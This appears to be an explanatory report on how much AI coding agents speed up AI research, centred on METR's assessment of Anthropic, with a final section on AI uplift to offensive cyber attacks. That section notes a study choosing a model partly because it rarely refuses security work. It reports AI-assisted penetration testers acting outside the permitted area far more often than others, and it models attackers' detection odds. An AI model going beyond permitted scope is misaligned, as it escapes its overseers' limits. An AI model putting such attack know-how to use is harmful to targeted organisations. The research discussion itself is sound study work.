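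Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress is also easily confused with doubling the speed of overall progress. Kwa estimates that reaching Anthropic's twofold threshold takes an uplift of about 3.5, but that figure is for doubling algorithmic progress. If the threshold refers to overall capability progress, as Cotra reads it, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast, and Greenblatt calculates that this takes an uplift of about 5.3. He thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require around 8.

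Anthropic's own figure was far higher. In April 2026, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would be about 40-fold if it was seeing the fourfold uplift its staff reported. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this figure, which would imply a labor exponent of about 0.25 in his formula, below his range. He suspected that the staff survey mostly captured vague impressions, and guessed that the true uplift at the time was about 1.55-fold.

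U in these formulas measures how much faster people work, and making people work faster is worth more than increasing their number by the same factor. Ten researchers can't do ten times the work of one, because they have to coordinate and some steps must follow others. An answer to "How many people would you have to hire to replace AI?" is therefore too high to use as U. METR asked a question of this kind in its 2026 survey, so the results need converting before they can be used in the formulas.

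### Working backward from faster progress

Cotra worked backward from METR's finding that capability growth at Anthropic had doubled, calculating the researcher uplift needed to cause it.

She estimated that algorithmic progress must go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it. She assumed that labor and computing power matter about equally, which means an exponent of 0.5 on labor. Labor must therefore become 4 to 9 times as effective, the square of the algorithmic speedup.

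She raised this to perhaps 10 because the faster pace had already lasted for months. Researchers who make discoveries faster also use up the easy ones faster, so they need more and more help to maintain the pace.

The allowance for discoveries getting harder can be large. Suppose a company's total research effort, in people and computing power, must normally double every year to keep algorithmic progress steady. If progress goes twice as fast, the company needs twice the normal effort at the start. A year later, it has made two years' worth of discoveries, so it needs four times the effort normal for that date. With an exponent of 0.5, the required labor uplift rises from 4 at the start to 8 after six months and 16 after a year. Cotra's increase to 10 is small by comparison.

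Working backward magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused all of it, and algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, the required labor uplift ranges from about 2 to 16 times, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

Cotra's estimate of 10 also isn't evidence that coding tools caused the acceleration, because she calculated it by assuming that AI was the cause. Running her initial range of 4 to 9 forward through the same assumptions just gives back the algorithmic speedup of 2 to 3 that she started with. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift, which is separate evidence but has the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

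Cotra's and Kwa's estimates are easier to reconcile than they look. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and counted only help with coding, while Cotra was describing the autumn, when Anthropic's staff had better models. But even with a generous allowance for better models and help with other work, Cotra's figure is right only if uplift rose very rapidly over a few months.

### Can labor replace computing power?

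Greenblatt's and Cotra's formulas assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and computing power. Doubling labor then always raises research output by the same percentage, however scarce computing power becomes. A lower elasticity would cap the gain from adding labor.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the more general formula:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

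F is research effort, K is computing power for research, L is labor (the amount of thinking that people and AI do), and γ is the weight on computing power. Here σ is the elasticity between labor and computing power, not between code and other work.

With γ at 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 would speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.55 times at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 1.8 times at an elasticity of 1. An uplift of 10 would speed it up by 2.0 times at the lower elasticity and 3.5 times at the higher one. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor would give a speedup of no more than 2.2 times. The elasticity therefore matters only moderately for the uplift that Kwa estimated, but it could determine whether progress keeps accelerating.

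An elasticity of 0.5 would also be hard to reconcile with METR's assessment. Doubling overall capability growth requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.5 times as fast, which is above the ceiling of 2.2. If METR is right that overall growth doubled, mostly because of AI, either labor substitutes for computing power more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or agents are helping researchers get more out of each chip.

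**Estimates from company data.** The paper estimated the elasticity from data on AI companies' staff and computing power, using two versions of its model. Labor and computing power were substitutes in one version but complements in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier. If they are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

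The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a company with more labor can run many cheap tests. If they have to test a technique at nearly the size of the latest model, experiments become more expensive with each generation, and clever researchers can't do much about it. Some techniques probably work the same way at any size while others don't, so a single elasticity may not describe all research.

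The estimates also use wages and the price of computing power, and assume that companies divide their spending so that another dollar on either researchers or computing power would add the same amount of research. AI companies may be far from that point, because good researchers are hard to hire at any salary, chips can take a long time to arrive, and a company may buy computing power mainly to serve customers.

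Greenblatt thinks the elasticity is close to 1, at least for increases of less than about 30 times. A very low elasticity would mean that adding labor is nearly useless without more chips. Hiring more researchers a few years ago, when AI companies had far less computing power, would then have achieved almost nothing, which is hard to believe.

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run was the main limit on acceleration. One said their work already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, so unlimited thinking wouldn't speed it up enormously.

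Kokotajlo and Lifland cite interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies in March 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The interviewees expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. They took the shortage of computing power seriously, and most still expected a large acceleration, but the scenario involved far more labor than today's coding agents provide.

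Kokotajlo and Lifland also polled six AI safety researchers about their own work. The median answers were that a tenth of the computing power would slow them to 0.6 times their present speed, while ten times as much would raise it to only 1.18 times. At an elasticity of 1, a tenfold increase should multiply speed by the same factor that a tenfold cut divides it by, which here is about 1.67. The much smaller gain the researchers expected suggests an elasticity below 1.

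Six people is a tiny sample, and safety research often needs less computing power than work on the largest models. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assumed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow a leading company to 0.4 times its normal speed, rather than 0.6. From this they estimated that making everyone 30 times faster would speed up algorithmic progress about 7 times. Greenblatt's formula gives 6.5, but their agreement is weak support for either figure because both depend heavily on judgment.

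Computing power for experiments is also growing. Kwa assumes it triples every year, which in Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about 5 times as high. Much of this growth in effort is needed just to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find, but with computing power growing, a shortage of chips today needn't hold research at its present pace.

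### Research judgment

A formula that multiplies the amount of code doesn't account for how well researchers choose experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researchers instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, more than the entire speedup Kwa estimated from eight times as much code.

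If AI has poor research taste, automating coding will bring only a limited gain, and people with good taste will become the scarce resource. This fits the two failed attempts at open-ended research described earlier, in which agents wrote working code but made little progress on the main question. But AI can already judge some research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

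Choosing between two ideas is much easier than coming up with a good one, and experiments that a benchmark can settle are the easiest to judge. Still, an AI that chooses well could be very useful to a company short of computing power. Suppose a team has enough computing power to test 20 of its 100 ideas, and ten of the 100 would work. If it chose at random, it would find two working ideas on average. If an AI helped it choose so that 20% of the ideas it tested worked, it would find four, as many as it would find at random with twice the computing power.

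So forecasts that treat research judgment as fixed could be too low, even if their estimate of the coding speedup is right. Faster coding could also improve judgment indirectly, because researchers who see the results of more experiments get more practice at predicting them. Or it could make judgment worse, if people run whatever is easy to code instead of thinking about what they want to learn.

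### Will a faster pace last?

A one-time gain in researcher uplift raises the rate of progress only temporarily. If each improvement takes more effort to find than the one before, a company whose AI stops getting better will gradually return to its old pace, though it stays ahead of where it would have been. *AI 2027*'s timelines model left out this effect and treated a lasting twofold uplift in software research as a lasting doubling of the growth rate.

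The faster pace can last if better algorithms produce better AI, which then provides the extra effort. Forethought studied whether automating AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion" by comparing how fast AI software was improving with how fast the research effort behind it was growing. It concluded that software was probably improving faster, so fully automated research would keep accelerating even as ideas got harder to find. In a related forecast, Forethought estimated that full automation would initially speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

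The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave less optimistic results for the feedback loop. In one scenario, AI had fully automated research and only its research taste kept improving, while computing power and coding ability stayed fixed. With median assumptions, each doubling of the speedup took 20% longer than the one before, but doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

Both results describe AI that can do all of the research. When AI mainly writes code, the feedback loop is weaker, because the parts of the job AI can't do soon limit how much better models help. A coding speedup therefore supports a forecast of runaway progress only if AI also gets better at the rest of research.

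### The data that would settle it

AI companies could work out most of the missing numbers from records they already have or could easily keep. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI would show the share that went to coding, which matters more to Kwa's result than the elasticity does. The share they spend on coding now would show the elasticity between code and other work, assuming they divide their time sensibly. In Kwa's calculation, a share of 17% would point to an elasticity of 0.5, and 83% to an elasticity of 2.

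Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track researchers' time, the number of researchers, how they divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of staff. They consider all but the time records fairly straightforward to collect. The spending share would help estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power. As computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, its share of spending should fall if the two are complements and rise if they are substitutes. Companies would have to separate research spending from the cost of serving customers, which could easily hide the pattern.

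An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly give some research teams twice their usual computing power for three months, and separately give some teams its newest coding agent while others kept the previous one, so nobody would have to work without AI. The company could then compare how much each team had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, measured on tests the teams hadn't seen.

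Researchers could estimate the exponent on labor from the effect of the extra computing power. If the exponent is 0.7, doubling computing power should raise a team's progress by about 23%. If it is 0.3, the gain should be about 62%. Giving some teams both treatments would let researchers estimate the elasticity, because at an elasticity of 1 the new agent should help by the same percentage whether or not a team has extra computing power. If the agent helps much more when a team has extra computing power, labor and computing power are complements, and a shortage of chips will hold back later gains from faster coding.

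## What has been observed inside AI companies

No AI company has published the results of such an experiment. The nearest substitute is METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on November 5, 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to and how much of any difference came from AI, but it didn't time anyone's coding.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, studied internal data on benchmark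 scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on them. Readers therefore know in general terms that the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

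Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. A wish to please Anthropic could have pushed the estimate either way, because investors may like fast progress, but a doubling would mean that Anthropic had reached a warning threshold in its own safety policy.

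### The index behind "twice as fast"

Most of the METR team, though not all of it, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main published measurement behind this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark:

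P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

P is the share of the benchmark a model should get right, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply results improve with capability. Fitting all the curves together puts every model on one scale, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. METR included models that Anthropic never released and dated them by the day most employees got access to them.

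METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend in METR's graph as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. The shape matters a great deal. Under the formula above, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts nearly 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. That is reasonable if the last few questions are very hard, but not if they are badly written. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

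Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with its best models getting nearly everything right. The newest models provide the evidence of acceleration, so that evidence comes from the part of the scale that is hardest to calibrate. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The public index makes a speedup likely, but METR's confidence in a doubling also depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

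METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower estimate could be the misleading one.

A steady amount of tuning to benchmarks would raise scores throughout without changing the ratio between the two growth rates, so tuning could produce a false acceleration only if Anthropic had started doing more of it around October 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change also appears in Epoch's ordinary index, without any of Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a company can tune its models to public benchmarks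 too.

METR thinks the newer unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible than a single jump at Claude Mythos. dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits quite well. If so, part of last year's gain won't recur, and extending the full 1.9 into 2027 will overestimate progress.

Even a well-calibrated index of this kind would cover only well-specified tasks, and METR says their link to broader ability is uncertain.

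### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone makes the pace 1.7 times the historical one. The simplest calculation gives the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72.

The 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but the public version doesn't describe them in detail. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's guess is therefore based on its interviews, evidence that Anthropic redacted, and ruling out some other explanations.

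METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Hiring is harder to dismiss, because one Anthropic researcher named it as probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so hiring had already contributed to the earlier pace. More staff can explain an acceleration only if the workforce began growing faster or the new hires were unusually good.

Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. This is direct testimony that faster coding leads to more research, a step forecasters otherwise have to model. It doesn't show how large the effect is or how many of the extra experiments were worth running.

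The training compute in METR's finding doesn't necessarily include the chips that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55. If labor and computing power for experiments both grow by the same factor, labor supplies 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44% (0.55 × 80%).

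It is fair to credit AI with both over the past year, since it arguably caused the extra spending on chips. But a forecaster who wants to know how much research could speed up from better coding agents alone should use the smaller share, because Anthropic can't always buy chips as quickly as its agents improve.

nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace during 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in the same way until late 2025.

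Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, Anthropic had offered reasoning models since early 2025, so the explanation requires that it expanded this kind of training only later, and Anthropic knows whether it did. METR accepts that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, which is compatible with the idea. But METR also thinks that AI had become the main cause a year later, and outsiders can't tell whether that is right.

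**Why the cause matters.** *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI labor didn't cause the acceleration, then either hiring or computing power for experiments grew unusually fast, or the same effort produced more progress than before, which would also strengthen the loop. The hiring and computing explanations would therefore weaken forecasts of runaway progress the most, and a company can check them by counting its staff and chips.

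METR's other findings suggest that AI still mainly helps people. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months but wasn't confident about this. Davidson takes the acceleration as evidence against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps without faster growth in compute. The acceleration doesn't test his own more moderate view, that a shortage of compute might limit progress to several times today's pace.

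### What Anthropic has said about itself

Anthropic has published several figures for its own acceleration, some for people's speed and others for the company's overall progress. wunan, in *wunan's Shortform*, quotes the result of an earlier staff survey and doubts it, partly because of METR's early-2025 trial. Mowshowitz recalls the estimates in two later system cards, for Claude Opus 5.5 and a Haiku model.

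| Date or document | How much faster people feel | How much faster the company progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system card | Median 2 times, mean over 3, among heavy users | |
| March–April 2026 | Median 4 times | "Well short" of 2 times |
| August 2026, public risk report | | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August 2026, private version | | Just below 2 times, plausibly above |
| Opus 5.5 system card (September 2026) | | At least 1.5 times |
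| Haiku system card | | About 1.7 times |
| October 2026 | About 12 times | 1.9 times on the AECI (METR's estimate) |

The 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their work. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Voters may be the keenest users of AI, and they may count work they would never have done by hand. The March figure of 4 came from a survey, which is too different from an emoji poll for the two to give a meaningful growth rate. If the figures were comparable, the rise from 4 to 12 by October would mean that the speedup doubled about every four and a half months.

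In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticized the company's surveys. It objected to the small sample, the leading framing, the coarse response options, and Anthropic's decision to count one missing answer as a "no". METR also said the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't examine. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

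The possibility that METR said Anthropic had overlooked soon became the main issue. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

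METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the company's best guess, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is 2. METR still called it only plausible that the July models had crossed that threshold.

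Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling, provided the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough, so Anthropic could accept the consequences of crossing the threshold without agreeing that AI had already doubled its pace.

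That distinction has some merit. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained earlier rate. Progress at 1.9 times METR's baseline could therefore be well under twice the policy's. Still, Anthropic said in April that it was "well short" of a doubling and declared the threshold met in November, so any forecast that relied on the April statement was out of date within seven months.

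### Evidence from other developers

No other company has let outsiders publish a comparable assessment. OpenAI comes closest to having public data. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time at both companies.

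These loss curves can't show whether coding agents have sped up research. They don't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could double its progress on coding tasks through better reinforcement learning without any change in its loss curve. A larger training run can also reduce loss without any help from AI.

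OpenAI's other published evidence, such as its figure of 46% for research tasks lasting two to four hours, is about what agents can do, not how much faster OpenAI is progressing. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but Bot Mutiny reports that they were testing the system that monitors its AI agents. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes disclosures by leading companies in a single week of September that AI was increasingly building its next version, but these don't give a rate of speedup either.

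Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers appear to have published no estimates of how much AI has sped up their overall progress. Kinniment and colleagues test public models for skills relevant to AI research, which helps compare companies' releases. But a company's released models can lag behind the ones its researchers use, and testing a model can't show whether AI helped build it.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic alone whether its acceleration is a general effect of coding agents or something peculiar to the company. OpenAI's staff also have powerful agents, so if agents caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up again in 2026, after its gain from reasoning models in 2024. nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company so far. OpenAI's unreleased models could change that assessment, as Anthropic's unreleased models changed METR's.

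### How forecasters changed their dates

METR's estimate surprised people who had been studying the question closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the estimate and had not expected others to be, since Anthropic's system cards had already given estimates of at least 1.5.

How far off Greenblatt was depends partly on which of METR's figures is right. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the figure METR got with all developers' models, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI's contribution is 1.32 times, barely above the top of his range. If the true acceleration is 1.9 times, AI's contribution is 1.72 times.

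The *AI 2027* team had already been moving its forecasts earlier. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had concluded that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Their August forecasts were only slightly earlier, though by then Lifland and colleagues had stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need.

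After METR's report, the team calculated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by several methods:

| Method used by Lifland and colleagues in November 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Each added index point brings a growing amount of extra uplift | July or December 2027 |
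| Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |

The team also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The first three methods all depend on METR's findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The other two use Anthropic's automation data and its staff's own reports, and both give dates toward the later end of the table. The team noted that neither accounts for automation speeding up further progress, and that self-reports may be too optimistic.

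The model in the first row had given a very low probability to the acceleration it was now made to match. The team kept only the simulated histories that fit and asked whether the model was wrong in some other way, but reached no firm conclusion about the cause of the mismatch. It also found that requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 gave later forecast dates, because this implied slower growth between May and November than in most of the matching histories.

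Davidson shifted strongly toward expecting full automation of AI research sooner, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating afterward. He is less confident about that acceleration than *AI 2027* seems to be.

All of these revisions rely on METR's estimate with little adjustment. Trusting it is a reasonable bet, since METR is careful and saw private data, but forecasters who cite one another's new dates aren't adding independent evidence. If the acceleration turns out to be a factor of 1.4, or if computing power for experiments explains half of it, most of the dates should move later again.

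### Disclosures that would settle the dispute

Anthropic has started publishing some of the information outsiders need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The share of research that AI performs, like the share of code it writes, can't be converted into a speedup.

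Data on computing power could be more useful if Anthropic separated experiments from final training runs and published quarterly growth rates back to early 2024. Research staff headcount over the same period would help test the hiring explanation. These figures would show whether either input started growing faster in late 2025, without revealing what any experiment was about. Anthropic could also publish how much computing power it put into reinforcement learning each quarter, relative to the first. A sharp rise in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation.

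The most valuable missing figure is the rate of algorithmic progress. Anthropic could report how much computing power it would have needed in each quarter to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Competitors would learn little if it published the figures a year late and left out the techniques behind them. Forecasters could then check directly whether algorithmic progress had sped up by the roughly 2.5 times that a doubling requires, instead of inferring it from benchmark scores.

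An outside group could address tuning and saturation by writing new tests that no developer had seen and running every Anthropic model since early 2024 on them, including the unreleased ones. Some of the tasks should be deliberately vague and graded by experts instead of automatically. If progress from older to newer models accelerated as much on these tasks as on well-specified ones, the main doubt about the AECI's relevance to research would largely disappear.

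Staff surveys need less secrecy than the material above. In April, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey question behind its fourfold figure and how long people spent answering it. Redwood also wanted senior figures such as Jared Kaplan to give their own estimates of how much AI speeds up labor. It argued that if Anthropic considered the survey nearly meaningless, the company should say so or stop including such surveys in system cards.

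Companies will keep some evidence secret for good commercial reasons, but they can show it in confidence to more than one group. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. It would be quicker for Anthropic to show a second evaluator everything METR saw and have that evaluator estimate AI's share of the acceleration before discussing it with METR. Two separate estimates near 80% would be much stronger evidence than one. A second estimate of 40% would show that the private data leave as much room for disagreement as the public data do.

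## Do the coding results carry over to offensive cyber operations?

The coding results carry over in part. AI helps attackers write code, just as it helps other programmers, but studies of programmers don't cover the rest of an attack, such as breaking into a system or making money from the access. By December 2026, the direct evidence on attacks was good enough that forecasters no longer had to start from coding studies to predict cyber operations.

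### Which parts of an attack are coding

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, divides an attack into seven stages. Attackers gather information about the target, get initial access, establish a lasting foothold, obtain passwords or other credentials, gain higher privileges, move to other machines, and take what they want. Criminals still have to sell the data, collect a ransom or launder the money afterwards.

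Coding makes up much of the work of finding an unknown flaw in a program and building an exploit, a tool that takes advantage of it. Attackers also write short scripts in the middle stages of an attack to search machines and sort what they find. But they often get in without writing new code. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) points out that most real breaches involve stolen credentials, badly configured systems, deceived users, or known flaws that nobody has fixed. Faster programming helps little with these, though an agent that searches for them continuously might help a lot.

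Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, already use AI at every stage of their work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with experience of this work, and 159 had used AI for it in the past year. More than half of those users relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code. About 90% of respondents used AI in more than a quarter of cases when building exploits, and 82% did when extending an attack after the first success. But only 38% thought AI could extend an attack alone or with little checking. The respondents were volunteers from online security communities, which probably attract keen AI users.

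### What carries over from software work

Attackers keep more of the time AI saves them than software companies do, because they lose little of it to code review and maintenance. Nobody has to approve their code, and a tool that only has to work once can be messy. Review and maintenance do matter to criminals who sell the same tool to customers for years.

Whether an attack succeeded also tends to be easy to check, which suits coding agents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees this ease of checking as one reason AI favors attackers.

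METR's early-2025 study found that AI tools slowed developers down, but that result applies poorly to offensive cyber operations, because those developers knew their code well, while an attacker is usually seeing the target's systems for the first time.

Failure, however, does more harm to an attacker than to a programmer. A coding agent that breaks a test can try again, but an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose all access. If an attack takes 32 steps, and each has a 3% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out, the attacker finishes 0.97^32, or 38%, of the time. If an agent works faster but is easier to detect, and the risk per step rises to 6%, it finishes only 14% of the time.

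If using an agent cut the chance of success per attempt from 40% to 14%, it would be a bad choice for a spy who wants one particular company's secrets. A criminal who will take any victim might still use it, because if the agent allows ten attempts instead of one, the expected number of successes rises from 0.4 to 1.4.

Attackers also have to review AI output, because agents report weaknesses that aren't real. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, three-quarters of AI users said they checked AI output substantially before building on it.

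### People with and without AI

The largest controlled trial on this question found little clear benefit from AI. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people below expert level attempted attack exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

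Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the novices who finished with AI were less skilled than those who finished without it, and 2.2 would be too low an estimate of the speedup. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers who use a model without safeguards wouldn't lose that time.

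Yu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a newer model and found a much bigger effect. They paired 40 testers, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this Chinese model partly because it rarely refuses authorized security work. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

| Average per tester, unless stated | With AI | Without AI |
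|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| High or critical findings | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Testers with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who acted outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Testers with AI produced 2.7 times as many findings in the same hours, or 2.3 times as many counting only serious ones. This gain was far larger than the speedup of about 1.22 for returning developers in METR's late-2025 trial. The task suited AI well, since the network was new to everyone, it had many weaknesses, and testers could quickly check each one. However, the highest-scoring tester worked without AI.

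The same model also attacked the network once by itself. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average tester with AI, but never got into the internal network. The testers who worked with the model stepped in 1,131 times in total, each about once every eight or nine minutes. They did so most often after the first break-in, when they had to decide where to go next.

Testers with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by testers without it, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Criminals have no permitted area, but touching more machines than necessary gives defenders more chances to discover them.

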